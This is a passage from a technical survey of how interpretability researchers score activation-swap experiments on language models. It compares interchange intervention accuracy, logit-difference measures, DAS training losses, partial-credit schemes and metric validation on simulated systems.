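Both papers treat an FLDD of 100 percent as a threshold. Makelov and colleagues say that above it, the swap makes the network prefer the wrong name "more often than not", and Wu and colleagues say that the swap then produces the right counterfactual prediction on average.

The gradient direction doesn't fit this description well. Its average FLDD was 111.5 percent, which corresponds to an average lead of about 0.4 for John, but the network answered John on only 45.1 percent of the pairs. With its unreadable part removed, the direction still had an FLDD of 106.5 percent and an accuracy of 40.6 percent. Even the whole residual stream, with an FLDD of 123.6 percent, changed just over half of the answers.

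Some pairs with large margins may have raised the average, as in the earlier examples of uneven swaps. Another likely cause is that tokens other than the two names were sometimes the top answer. On untouched test sentences, the right name scored higher than the wrong one about 99 percent of the time but was the top answer only 91 percent of the time. If other tokens are the top answer at least as often after a swap, John could outscore Mary on more than half of the pairs but be the top answer on fewer than half. The published averages don't separate the two causes. Either way, an average FLDD above 100 percent doesn't show that a swap produces the predicted answer on most inputs.

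### Heads that score zero

Wu and colleagues also reran the search with their own training set-up, using 200 pairs of sentences and scoring by IIA. The learned residual direction after layer 8 scored 70 percent and the learned MLP direction 4 percent, close to the original figures.

They then looked for where the position signal enters. A direction in the residual stream going into layer 8 scored about 11 percent, and one in the combined output of that layer's attention heads scored about 48 percent, so those heads contribute a great deal. But directions trained on each head separately all scored 0 percent.

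To find out which heads matter, Wu and colleagues trained a direction on the heads' concatenated outputs, leaving out one head at a time. Accuracy fell most when they left out head 6 or head 10, the two heads in layer 8 that Wang and colleagues had identified by other means. Head 6 alone gave 0 percent accuracy, and heads 6 and 10 together gave less than 20 percent. Accuracy approached its full value only as they added more heads. They conclude that the signal is spread over the heads, which need to act together.

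These results weaken their reading of the MLP result. If 4 percent is a failure to find structure, head 6's 0 percent should count as one too, yet they rank head 6 among the most important heads in the layer. They could identify its importance only because they also tested heads in combination. Makelov and colleagues had already warned that accuracy may mislead for a single component.

The same results also count against the claim that a graded score is needed to find partial contributors. Wu and colleagues found heads 6 and 10 with accuracy alone, by swapping many heads at once so that the total effect was large enough to cross the threshold. This takes more experiments than measuring a logit difference once per head, but it measures the joint effect directly instead of assuming that individual effects add up. The MLP could be tested the same way, by adding its direction to the heads and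 checking whether the joint accuracy rises.

### Where the two sides differ

Neither side thinks the layer 8 MLP carries the position of the names. Makelov and colleagues think the swap switches on a pathway the network doesn't use for the task, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the MLP's activations carry hardly any information about position. Neither side disputes the table. The 2024 conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper contains the same figures and adds Atticus Geiger as an author, who also co-wrote the reply.

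The two groups disagree about what a partial effect shows. Makelov and colleagues consider cutting the odds by a factor of five a real effect, which someone who didn't already know the circuit might take as evidence that the MLP matters. In their view, the near-zero accuracy doesn't prevent this mistake, because components that really do contribute have near-zero accuracy too. Wu and colleagues hold that a swap that doesn't change the answer hasn't located the variable, so the result isn't misleading.

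A researcher using accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction, but the same threshold would have led them to miss head 6. With FLDD, they would have noticed the MLP direction but had no sign from the score of a problem with it. The evidence against the direction came from two controls, swapping the whole MLP and swapping only the direction's readable part. These controls work with either score, but their results are much easier to see with FLDD, which drops from 46.7 to 13.5 percent, than with accuracy, which drops from 4.2 to 0.2 percent.

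### What the search was trained to do

The MLP direction was also found by optimization, and DAS trains on a graded loss whichever score researchers later report. Makelov and colleagues trained their directions to maximize the logit difference between the name that the position hypothesis predicts and the other name, which is nearly the quantity that FLDD measures. They computed FLDD on new sentences, so the 46.7 percent doesn't come from memorizing the training names. But a search over 3,072 dimensions for the largest shift will use any combination of dimensions that produces a large shift.

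A logit-difference loss also has no natural stopping point. If a swap already makes the network prefer John by as much as it used to prefer Mary, a larger preference still lowers the loss. The more common choice is cross-entropy, the loss $L$ against the counterfactual answer, whose slope with respect to Mary's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\text{Mary}}}=P_{\text{Mary}}$$

It improves as Mary's logit falls, but only in proportion to the probability Mary still has, so it levels off once John is nearly certain. Until then, it too improves as the effect grows.

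### *Whose Effect Is It?*

In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much these losses inflate the effects of learned swaps. They used 90 tasks, including IOI, and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each case they trained a single direction at the last state before the output, starting from the same three random directions for every loss. They then compared its effect on test pairs with the total effect $T$, the change in log odds when the source input replaces the whole base input. Swapping the whole state at this point has exactly the effect $T$ and requires no training.

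They kept the 1,168 combinations of task and model with enough test pairs and a clearly positive $T$. The ranges below run from the lowest model median to the highest.

| Swap | Effect as a multiple of $T$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state, no training | exactly 1 | 93–97% |
| DAS with cross-entropy | 1.64–3.00 | 96–100% |
| DAS with squared error aimed at $T$ | typically within 3% of 1 | 86–94% |

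With cross-entropy, swapping the learned direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole state in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations. The two DAS rows used the same starting directions and training data, so the loss explains the difference between them. With the squared-error loss, the effect was close to that of the whole-state swap, but accuracy was somewhat lower.

Cross-entropy sometimes failed to exceed $T$ even though some direction could have. Almost all of these cases came from one group of sentences, in which the base answer was "ever". The models gave "ever" a probability of less than 1 percent, and cross-entropy barely rewards lowering the logit of an answer that is already so unlikely.

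Geometry explains why swapping part of the state can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. To a first approximation, the effect of a swap along one direction is the difference between the inputs along that direction times the output's sensitivity to it. Suppose the state changes by (1, 0) between the inputs and the output's sensitivity is (1, 1).

- Swapping the whole state gives 1.
- Swapping along the direction halfway between the two vectors gives 1.207.
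- Swapping the remaining, perpendicular part gives −0.207.

If the output depends on (0, 1) instead, swapping the whole state has no effect, because the inputs don't differ along that direction. Swapping along the halfway direction still gives 0.5. This is a simplified version of the MLP case, where the output depends on a constant part of the state rather than the part that varies between inputs.

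When all pairs share one readout direction, the largest effect a single direction can have depends only on the angle $\theta$ between the change in the state and the direction that the output reads:

$$\frac{\text{largest effect}}{\text{whole-state effect}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees on tasks that contrast only two answers, which allows an effect about 3.3 times as large as the whole state's. The formula, calculated before any training, predicted the largest effect they could find with a median error of 2 to 6 percent, depending on the model. The excess persists on new sentences because all the sentences share the same geometry. On IOI with two names, cross-entropy DAS exceeded $T$ on unseen templates in all 13 models they tested.

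The excess is also common inside the network. In six small models, they trained a direction at each part of the sentence in every second layer and compared its effect with that of the whole state at the same place. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole state in 16,489 of 18,221 places. In 4,300 places, DAS had an effect but the whole state had no significant effect, even when they combined it with the state at another part of the sentence. Most of those DAS effects were small, with a median of 4 percent of $T$, but one in ten exceeded 43 percent.

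Much of the excess inside the network comes from changes in attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their values from the unswapped run, 58 percent of DAS's total excess disappeared, while the whole-state swaps kept 90 percent of their effect. A learned direction can make later tokens attend to the swapped position when the natural change in the state would not.

Using $T$ as the loss target does not solve the problem in the middle of the network, because one position in one layer usually carries only part of the total effect. There, the effects learned with a squared-error loss targeting $T$ still exceeded the effect of swapping the whole state by a median of 9 percent of $T$, almost as much as the 11 percent for cross-entropy. When the squared-error loss instead targeted the effect of the whole-state swap at the same layer and position, the learned effects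 came close to that effect.

DAS had a larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 places inside the network, and at 8,800 of them its accuracy was also significantly higher, with medians of 33 percent for DAS and 16 percent for the whole state. A researcher who avoids FLDD and reports only IIA can therefore still attribute to the network an effect that the training loss produced.

The loss also affects how methods rank. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, scores methods for finding variables by the shift in log odds, and its published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code passed the token positions of the base and source in the wrong order, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected it, simpler methods such as the difference between class averages came close to the whole-state score on those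 tasks, while DAS stayed above it. They attribute DAS's higher scores to an excess shift in log odds rather than better localization.

### The 2023 table with the whole state as reference

In Makelov and colleagues' table, swapping the MLP direction had an effect of 46.7 percent, compared with −8 percent for the whole MLP, so by this standard none of the direction's effect belongs to the MLP's normal contribution. Swapping the residual direction, which both sides accept, had an effect of 140.7 percent, compared with 123.6 percent for the whole residual stream, so about an eighth of its effect is excess. Its accuracy was also 20 points higher than the whole stream's. The comparison is fair here because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the order of the names, so swapping the whole state doesn't bring in a different name or object.

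The presence or absence of an excess doesn't settle whether a direction is the right one. In the toy network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as swapping all three hidden units, so comparing effect sizes would not detect it. Two other pieces of evidence support the residual direction. Its cosine similarity with the gradient direction, which Makelov and colleagues derived from the name movers without DAS, is 0.78, while two random directions in that space would typically have a similarity of about 0.03. The heads that write to it differently depending on which name comes first are also the ones that Wang and colleagues had already identified as the source of the signal.

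## Outputs that nearly match the predicted answer

When a swap along Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction failed to make GPT-2 small answer John, the network may have kept answering Mary or answered something else. IIA counts both as failures, along with answers very close to the predicted one.

The earlier addition example helps tell the failures apart. Swapping the partial sum from 4, 5, 6 into 1, 3, 5 should change the answer from 9 to 14.

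| Output after the swap | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 9, with a smaller lead | The place carries part of the variable, other components undid part of the swap, or the swap did some damage |
| 13 | The variable is there in a blurred form, or the network computes something slightly different |
| 15 | The place carries the finished answer, since 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| 19 | The swap set the first digit but not the second |
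| fourteen | The swap worked and the matching rule is too strict |
| "the", or broken text | The swap damaged the computation |

The outputs 13 and 15 both miss the predicted answer, 14, by one. But a rival hypothesis predicts 15, so giving both outputs the same partial credit would discard the most useful information about them.

### Counting each kind of answer

The simplest remedy is to report the share of swaps that end in each kind of answer:

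$$s_{\text{counterfactual}}+s_{\text{base}}+s_{\text{source}}+s_{\text{other}}=1$$

The first share is IIA. Suppose two swaps, D and E, produce these answers on 100 pairs:

| | Counterfactual answer | Base answer | Source's own answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap D | 40 | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| Swap E | 40 | 5 | 50 | 5 |

IIA is 40 percent for both swaps. Swap D usually either produces the predicted answer or leaves the answer unchanged, which is consistent with a variable spread over several places. Swap E produces the source's answer half the time, so the swapped place probably holds a finished answer on many pairs.

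Counts miss probability shifts that are too small to change the answer, so they work best alongside the probabilities of individual answers. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of how multimodal models use spatial facts, reports both. None of its 384 main swaps in a 9-billion-parameter model produced the counterfactual answer. Thirteen generated answers did change, and the log-probability of the original answer fell on average. The log-probability of the counterfactual answer showed no clear change, since the confidence interval for the shift included zero. A score based only on the original answer would have shown an effect, even though the swaps gave no sign of moving the model toward the predicted answer.

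### When several answers are acceptable

Some hypotheses predict a set of answers. A swap then counts as a match if the output belongs to the set $A$ that the causal model allows, and a graded version compares the probability inside the set with the probability outside it:

$$\sum_{y\in A}P_y-\sum_{y\notin A}P_y$$

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used this score on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 is valid. The sums in the score are over two-digit years. GPT-2 small scored 81.7 percent on 10,000 sentences. A score of 100 percent would mean that the model put all its probability on valid years.

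Suppose we take a sentence about 1732 and swap in the start year from a sentence about 1764. The acceptable endings are then 65 to 99, so 70 is a match and 50 is not. The test is useless in the opposite direction, with a base of 1764 and a source of 1732. Every year after 1764 is also after 1732, so a swap with no effect would pass.

A network could also pass by always answering 99. Hanna and colleagues guard against this with a second score, the probability of the year just after the start year minus the probability of the year just before it. A network that always answers 99 scores 0 for almost every start year. GPT-2 small scored 6.0 percent, which is low because it spreads its probability over many later years.

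They then tested a circuit by giving it the normal sentences and giving the rest of the network sentences with a start year ending in 01. The first score fell only from 81.7 to 72.7 percent, and the second rose to 8 percent. When they swapped the two inputs, the first score dropped to −36.6 percent.

Sets also handle the same answer in different words. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which decodes hidden states instead of swapping them, has a matching rule that would work for swaps too. For a chemical element or a city, it accepts:

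- the chemical symbol, with the same capitalization
- any token that contains one of the English or Chinese names, or is contained in one, provided it has at least four Latin or two Chinese characters

Under this rule, "Au" and "gold" match gold, but "au" doesn't. The length limit keeps out short fragments, but "Golden" would still pass. A looser rule also makes unrelated outputs more likely to match, so the researcher should apply it to a control swap too.

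### Answers on an ordered scale

If answers have an order, we can measure how far the output moved from the base answer $b$ toward the counterfactual answer $c$:

$$\text{progress}=\frac{o-b}{c-b}$$

Here $o$ is the output after the swap. In the addition example, an output of 13 gives (13 − 9) / (14 − 9), or 80 percent. The researcher has to justify the scale, as with the distances used in approximate abstraction.

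The prompt in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) defines a numeric scale for the outputs. It asks Gemma 3 27B, an open language model, to rate its confidence in its own trivia answers using ten labels, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Kumaran and colleagues scored each label by the midpoint of its range. If a swap should move the rating from "Almost certain" to "Unlikely" (0.3–0.4) but the model answers "Better than even" (0.5–0.6), the midpoints are 0.95, 0.35 and 0.55. Progress toward the predicted rating is 67 percent, while exact match gives 0.

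Damage to the model can look like partial success on such a scale. If the base rating is 0.85 and the source rating is 0.15, a model that picked a label at random after the swap would average 0.50, halfway to the predicted rating. Damage may also push the ratings in one direction. When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the answer tokens in another experiment, the model's confidence dropped to the lowest label.

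Their swap experiment controls for this. They copied the state at the line break after the answer from one question to another, where the source had either the opposite level of confidence or the same one. Each of the 400 high-confidence questions received both kinds of source, as did each question in the low-confidence set. Sources matched recipients in length. A swap that only disturbs the model should do about as much harm with either source.

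Interventions using sources with the opposite confidence moved the ratings toward the sources' level more than the controls did, most strongly at layer 26. Ratings moved both up and down, and damage from the intervention does not easily explain a rise from low to high confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues also measured how often the first token changed and how far the original label's logit fell relative to the average for the other nine labels. Both measures agreed with the midpoint score, but neither shows by itself whether the rating went up or down. They had reworded the labels so that each began with a different token, so the first token identified the whole answer, which it often doesn't for numbers and names.

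### Answers of more than one token

An intervention may get the first token right and the rest of the answer wrong. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studied cases where researchers could decode the answer from a model's internal states but the model failed to give it. Editing those states produced the right first token in 82.7 to 92.5 percent of the failures, but the full right answer in only 30.5 to 38.0 percent. Because the edits acted on the first step of generation and the later tokens depended on later states, the wrong endings don't show that the edits missed the information behind the first token. Checking the first token can also be too strict, since an accepted alternative name may start with a different token.

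*Inside VLM Chart Reading* scores whole answers instead, with the summed log-probabilities mentioned earlier. For an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$ on an input $x$, each term assumes that the model has already written the earlier tokens:

$$S_x(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

When each answer is scored as a whole, the difference between two scores is the margin between those answers. Suppose the prediction is 45, the rival is 40, and the model writes one digit at a time. The first digit is "4" with probability 0.9. After a "4", the second digit is "5" with probability 0.3 or "0" with probability 0.6.

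| | First digit | Whole answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.9 | 0.27 | −1.31 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.54 | −0.62 |

The first digit matches the prediction, but the margin for the whole answer is −0.69, so the model scores 40 higher than the predicted answer. This distinction mattered in the chart study because the study changed the height of a bar by only one axis tick (5 or 10 units).

The study reports the normalized recovery of this margin after swapping in image information from the original chart. That information came either from the area around the changed top of the bar or from the body of the bar, which was the same in both charts.

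| Swapped region | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed top of the bar | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Unchanged body of the bar | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The changed region had the larger effect on about 95 percent of the 500 questions in both models. But the unchanged body recovered a third to a half of the margin, probably because the vision part of each model mixes information between neighbouring regions before the swap. A researcher who tested only the body could have mistaken this for partial success at locating the bar's height.

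The sum needs to include the token that ends the answer. Otherwise the score for "5" also counts longer answers that begin with 5, such as 50.

### Comparing two numbers, one digit at a time

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one can miss by looking only at the first token. The paper studies how the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. Other researchers had found that models arrange numbers along curves in their internal states, and Hindupur and colleagues wanted to know whether the comparison uses those curves or only simple directions.

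In one test, the model must find the maximum of 55 and 33 in the base input and of 55 and 70 in the source input. After the swap, it should answer 33 if the swapped state encodes the position of the larger number, which is second in the source, or 70 if the state encodes the larger number itself. Successful swaps gave the smaller base number, which supports the position hypothesis.

Qwen reads and writes numbers digit by digit. The main IIA score counts a swap as a match if the most likely next token is the first digit of the predicted number. All numbers in a test begin with different digits, so the first digit is enough to distinguish 33 from 55 and 70. But it can't distinguish 33 from 30, which was the model's answer when Hindupur and colleagues swapped the whole state at the second number. In an appendix, they had the model generate the whole number and rescored the same swaps on 400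 test examples.

| Swapped state | First digit matches | Whole number matches |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state at the second number, layer 13 | 98.0% | 11.5% |
| One direction at the second number, layer 13 | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Plane of two directions, one for each number, layer 14 | 94.8% | 94.0% |
| Whole state at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| One direction at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0% | 94.0% |

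The first three rows are for sources that differ from the base in the second number, and the last two are for sources that differ in the first number. Swapping the whole state at the second number scores higher than swapping one direction when outputs are scored by first digit, but far lower when they are scored by whole number.

The wrong last digits match those of the source's larger number. The answer 30 combines the first digit of 33 with the last digit of 70. Likewise, when the prediction was 52 and the source's larger number was 89, the model answered 59. Hindupur and colleagues put these mixed answers in a separate category. The swap probably carried over the source's last digit along with the information about which number is larger, because it took place at the number's last digit. The base number's first digit was at the previous token, which the swap didn't change.

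The mixed answers support the claim about position and also show that swapping the whole state replaces more than the position. Numerical distance would hide this, because 30 is 3 away from its prediction and 59 is 7 away, although both come from the same kind of mixture.

The single directions and the plane lose at most three of the 400 matches when the whole number must match. Some of the losses are odd outputs such as 111 in place of 11. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that their main results don't depend on scoring the first token, and the rescoring supports this for the directions and planes their account relies on.

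The gap between 94.0 and 7.2 percent at the first number deserves more caution because the direction was learned with DAS, which can produce effects that the whole state doesn't have. The paper acknowledges this risk and partly addresses it with evidence from attention heads and neurons.

### Movement without a change of answer

With three numbers, IIA was often too close to zero to compare swaps, so Hindupur and colleagues switched to a measure they call position recovery. It is the normalized recovery of the margin between the first digits of the predicted number and the base answer, with the source run as the reference.

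The score could detect effects that IIA missed. For instance, when they swapped the state at the last token of the prompt, average recovery rose from 0.09 to 0.55 at layer 20, which they took to be the layer where the model reads out the position of the largest number.

A recovery of 1 doesn't mean success here, because the predicted answer isn't the correct answer on the source run. In the two-number example, 33 doesn't occur in the source. Suppose the margin is −12 on the base, −1 on the source and −7 after the swap. Recovery is 5/11, or 45 percent, although the base answer is still about 1,100 times as likely as the predicted answer. If the swap raised the margin to −1, recovery would be 100 percent, but the base answer would still be ahead.

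Hindupur and colleagues state that when IIA is near zero, this score measures how far the logits move, not whether the answer changes. They conclude that the model uses single directions both when it compares two numbers and when it compares three. The evidence for three is weaker because it rests more on the logits moving toward the predicted answer than on the model giving that answer. They claim only that the directions are sufficient to change the output, since the model may have other ways to compare numbers.

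### A near miss can be another hypothesis's prediction

The three-number results are a fair argument for partial credit. Exact match alone would have given the researchers almost no information, even though some swaps moved the logits much further than others. But a consistent near miss can also come from a different variable, and partial credit will then raise the score of the wrong hypothesis.

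Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied a task in which a model reads a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and answers a question about one of the people. The usual hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the right clause and looks up the answer there. To test this, they designed the swaps so that three hypotheses each predict a different answer. For example, the base input is the list above with the question "What does Tim love?", and the source input is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" with the question "What does Ann love?"

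| What the swapped state carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The position of the clause (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

With 20 clauses, the position hypothesis predicted the output well for positions near the start or end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 percent of the outputs. Many of the remaining outputs matched neither alternative and were near the predicted position.

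Suppose partial credit depends on distance, so that an output $d$ places from the prediction scores $1-d/19$. If 20 percent of the outputs are exact, 40 percent are one place off and 40 percent are two places off, the average score is 94 percent. This is weaker support for the position hypothesis than it appears, because an output chosen at random from the 20 clauses would score about 74 percent on average when the predicted position is the tenth.

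Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead built the near misses into a new causal model, in which the position signal spreads over neighbouring clauses and is widest in the middle of the list, while the other two signals each favour one clause. They fitted the causal model's weights on swaps in Gemma 2 2B, then compared its predicted probabilities with Gemma's on held-out combinations, using a similarity score from 0 to 1.

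| Causal model | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| All three signals, with a spread-out position signal | 0.95 |
| All three signals, with an exact position signal | 0.85 |
| Exact position signal only | 0.44 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.50 |

The exact position model did worse than uniform guessing, partly because it puts all its probability on one clause. The new model's score comes from predicting how often each near miss occurs. It has more fitted parameters than the old model, so the test on held-out combinations is important.

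If the same near miss keeps recurring, the researcher can write down a causal model that predicts it and run new swaps on which that model and the original one disagree. If the misses scatter evenly around the predicted answer and larger misses are rarer, a noisy version of the original variable is more plausible.

### Sorting the inputs instead of grading the outputs

The failures may also depend on the input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* gives the following procedure for checking this, starting from inputs that the network answers correctly.

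1. Swap the state between every pair of inputs, in both directions.
2. Connect two inputs if both swaps give exactly the predicted answer.
3. Search for a large group in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are connected, remove it, and repeat.
4. Train a classifier to predict from an input's features which group it belongs to, and check it on new inputs.

The paper tries this on a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens, each true half of the time. The researchers deliberately chose a crude hypothesis, that some place in the network carries the final answer. They found a place in the middle of the network with an IIA of about 78 percent, which might seem like a noisy copy of the answer.

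Comparing the two groups pointed to a different explanation. "A and B" was false in one group, so the answer was simply C, and true in the other. This pattern is expected if the location carries only C, and the expected IIA is then easy to calculate. The crude hypothesis predicts that the network will output the source's answer, but the network combines C from the source with "A and B" from the base.

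| "A and B" in the base | "A and B" in the source | Share of pairs | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 9/16 | always |
| false | true | 3/16 | half of the time |
| true | false | 3/16 | half of the time |
| true | true | 1/16 | always |

The total is 13/16, or 81 percent, close to the observed 78 percent. A place that carries C exactly would therefore be hard to distinguish from one that carries the answer imperfectly. The researchers made "A and B" a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which separated A from B. The result favours "(A and B) or C" over "(A or C) and (B or C)", although the two formulas always give the same answers.

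They also applied the method to the list task, with ten clauses. Only 24 percent of the pairs were connected. The main group consisted mostly of questions about the first three clauses and the last one, so the position hypothesis holds almost exactly there and fails in the middle. IIA was 90 percent on inputs selected by a classifier that used only the clause number, and 98 percent on inputs selected by one that used features of the model's internal state. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' account, in which the position signal is sharp at the ends of the list, and counts against an account in which the signal is equally noisy everywhere.

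High accuracy within a group can be trivial, however. In the third test, the researchers looked for the part of Llama 3.1 8B's state that stores the language spoken in a city. IIA was 14.3 percent overall but about 98 percent within the groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so a swap with no effect would also score close to 100 percent. The researchers conclude that the learned part distinguishes only coarsely between a few languages, but the within-group scores alone don't establish even that. The group in the logic task where "A and B" is true has the same weakness, because its answer is always "true". In the list task, most pairs within the main group involve questions about different clauses, so the swaps have to change the answer and the high score is informative.

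The method connects two inputs only when the outputs after swapping exactly match the predicted answers, so it can't detect an effect that is partial everywhere. If every swap moved the output halfway to the predicted answer, the method would connect only pairs whose answers shouldn't change. A graded score would detect the effect. The researchers tested mostly hypotheses with a single variable, and they note that large groups of connected inputs may be hard to find when several variables interact.

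## Tests of the scores against explanations known to be right or wrong

For most of the networks described so far, researchers had no independent way to check the hypothesis. When IIA and logit difference disagreed about a swap, they could explain the disagreement but couldn't show which score was right. To show that, they need a system whose workings they already know and some explanations they know to be wrong.

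### Ten simulated systems

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* tests more than thirty scores on ten systems, including a two-bit adder, a gas of 128 particles, a population of predators and prey, the MOS 6502 microprocessor and a small transformer compiled from a known program. Each system comes with an accepted simpler explanation, such as the ideal gas law for the particles, and with altered versions that make the explanation wrong. On a scale where 0 means no error, the researchers wanted a score of at most 0.10 for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for a wrong one.

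Scores that only compare outputs on ordinary inputs, including KL divergence, did not reliably separate right explanations from wrong ones. The researchers never computed KL after a swap inside a system, so its poor results are not evidence against using it to score swaps.

The scores that did best all relied on interventions inside the system. They included IIA and the researchers' own causal abstraction error (CAE), computed as follows.

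1. Choose one or more variables of the explanation at random, and a random value for each.
2. Set those variables to those values in the explanation, and put the real system into a matching state.
3. Run both and measure how far apart the outcomes are.
4. Average this distance over many interventions.

The full version of CAE also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. The explanation implies that these parts don't matter, so any change they cause counts as error.

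### Six planted errors

The most informative test used six very small systems, each with one planted error that shows up barely or not at all on ordinary inputs. The researchers ran every score 100 times on the correct and the wrong version and checked whether the results differed significantly.

| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE without the extra disturbance | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
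| It omits a resource that changes the final number of prey | missed | missed | detected |
| It omits two switches that can turn the output on | missed | missed | detected |
| It gives an intermediate variable the wrong value and cancels the mistake later | missed | detected | detected |
| It includes a link that doesn't exist | detected | detected | detected |
| It has the wrong rule for a state that no ordinary input produces | detected | detected | detected |
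| It leaves out a link that does exist | missed | detected | detected |

IIA detected two of the six errors, and the full CAE detected all six. The equations of the small systems suggest that CAE did better for reasons other than being a graded score.

In the system with the wrong intermediate value, the real computation doubles the input and adds 3. The wrong explanation triples the input, takes two thirds of the result and adds 3. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping in the system's intermediate value from the source input, 10, gives an output of 13. The same swap in the explanation copies 15 and also gives 13, since two thirds of 15 is 10. Because the outputs are identical, a graded comparison of them would also show a perfect match. The error appears only if we compare the intermediate values, 10 and 15, or set both to the same number. If both are set to 6,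 the real system gives 9 and the explanation gives 7.

IIA doesn't detect the omitted switches for a different reason. The output is on if the intermediate variable is on or if exactly one of the two switches is on, and both switches are ordinarily off. Swapping the intermediate variable doesn't change the switches, so the output always matches the prediction. The omitted resource is a similar case. CAE also failed to detect either error until the researchers disturbed the omitted parts.

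Exact matching can't explain why IIA missed the omitted link either. In that system, the input affects the output only through an intermediate variable, while the explanation treats the intermediate variable and the output as separate effects of the input. With the same base and source inputs, swapping the intermediate variable changes the system's output from 5 to 17, but the explanation predicts that it stays at 5. An exact match should fail here, just as it does in the reverse case, where the explanation includes a link that doesn't exist and IIA did detect the error. The researchers don't say why IIA missed this one.

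IIA detected the wrong rule for an unreachable state, which is also puzzling. Ordinary inputs set the intermediate variable only to 0 or 2, and the right and wrong rules disagree only when it is 1, so swapping in values from ordinary runs should not reveal the mistake. Two of IIA's six results therefore don't follow from the systems as the researchers describe them, and probably depend on details of the score's implementation.

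So none of IIA's four misses happened because a threshold hid a partial effect. CAE differs from IIA in three ways: it grades the outcome, it sets variables to chosen values instead of copying them, and in its full version it disturbs the omitted parts. The planted errors show that the last two differences matter, but they hardly test the first, because the study did not include a graded version of IIA that used the same swaps. The researchers also designed the errors and the winning score together, which makes its perfect result less surprising.

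### What grading added

The graded score did help with the gas simulation. The ideal gas law treats particles as points that don't interact, while the van der Waals equation corrects for their size and attraction. At low density, both predicted the simulated pressure well, with errors of 0.023 and 0.014 respectively. As the density rose, the error of the ideal gas law grew steadily, while that of the van der Waals equation stayed below 0.05 up to higher densities. Above a density of 0.45 (in the simulation's units), both failed.

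The researchers also gave the ideal gas law wrong exponents for temperature. The error was near zero at the correct exponent of 1, about 0.4 at 1.5 and about 0.7 at 0.5, so it reflected how wrong the law was. Counting exact matches would give every version of the law a score of zero, including the correct one, because a simulated pressure practically never equals the predicted one to the last digit.

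Small differences in the graded score are less reliable. At low density, the van der Waals equation did better at predicting pressure, but the ideal gas law did better at predicting volume (0.040 against 0.052) and temperature (0.028 against 0.044). Each figure comes from ten samples.

In the test of the mistake about the unreachable state, disturbing the omitted parts sometimes pushed the correct system into that state too. This raised the error of the correct explanation and made it harder to tell apart from the wrong one.

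### Rare errors

Neither kind of score can detect an error that the sampled interventions never trigger. One test of this used transformers compiled from a program that ranks the tokens in a sequence by size. It scored a wrong explanation that failed only when the first token was the smallest, giving that token the highest rank instead of the lowest. In a sequence of length $\ell$, this happens with probability $1/\ell$. Detecting the error in 95 percent of attempts took about $2.5\ell$ interventions, or about 38 for a sequence of 15 tokens.

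An explanation with this flaw is correct on 14 out of 15 inputs, so its exact-match score could be as high as 93 percent. It would be easy to attribute the missing 7 percent to noise. The number of interventions needed depended on how rare the error was, and the researchers conclude that it doesn't depend on the size of the network.

### Equally sized circuits

The simulated systems are far simpler than a language model that learned its task from text. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* moves closer to actual practice by comparing circuits in pairs. It covers four behaviours of pretrained models (IOI, greater-than, completing a Python docstring and forming an acronym) and ten semi-synthetic models, which are small transformers built to carry out a known computation.

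They ran four automatic search methods 30 times on each task, which gave 1,680 circuits. All circuits for a task had the same size, so a circuit couldn't score better just by including more of the network. The researchers evaluated each circuit in two ways:

- On 100 prompts, they replaced all signals outside the circuit and computed the KL divergence from the full network's output.
- On 100 other prompts, they replaced the signals with those from three other prompts in turn and counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full network. For greater-than, they instead counted how often it gave a valid year.

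A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the circuit with the better KL score has the lower rate of agreement. On the four pretrained tasks, this happened in 13.2 percent of pairs from Edge-SP, which trains a mask over the network's connections, and in 24.4 percent of pairs from EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients. The rates for the other two methods fell in between.

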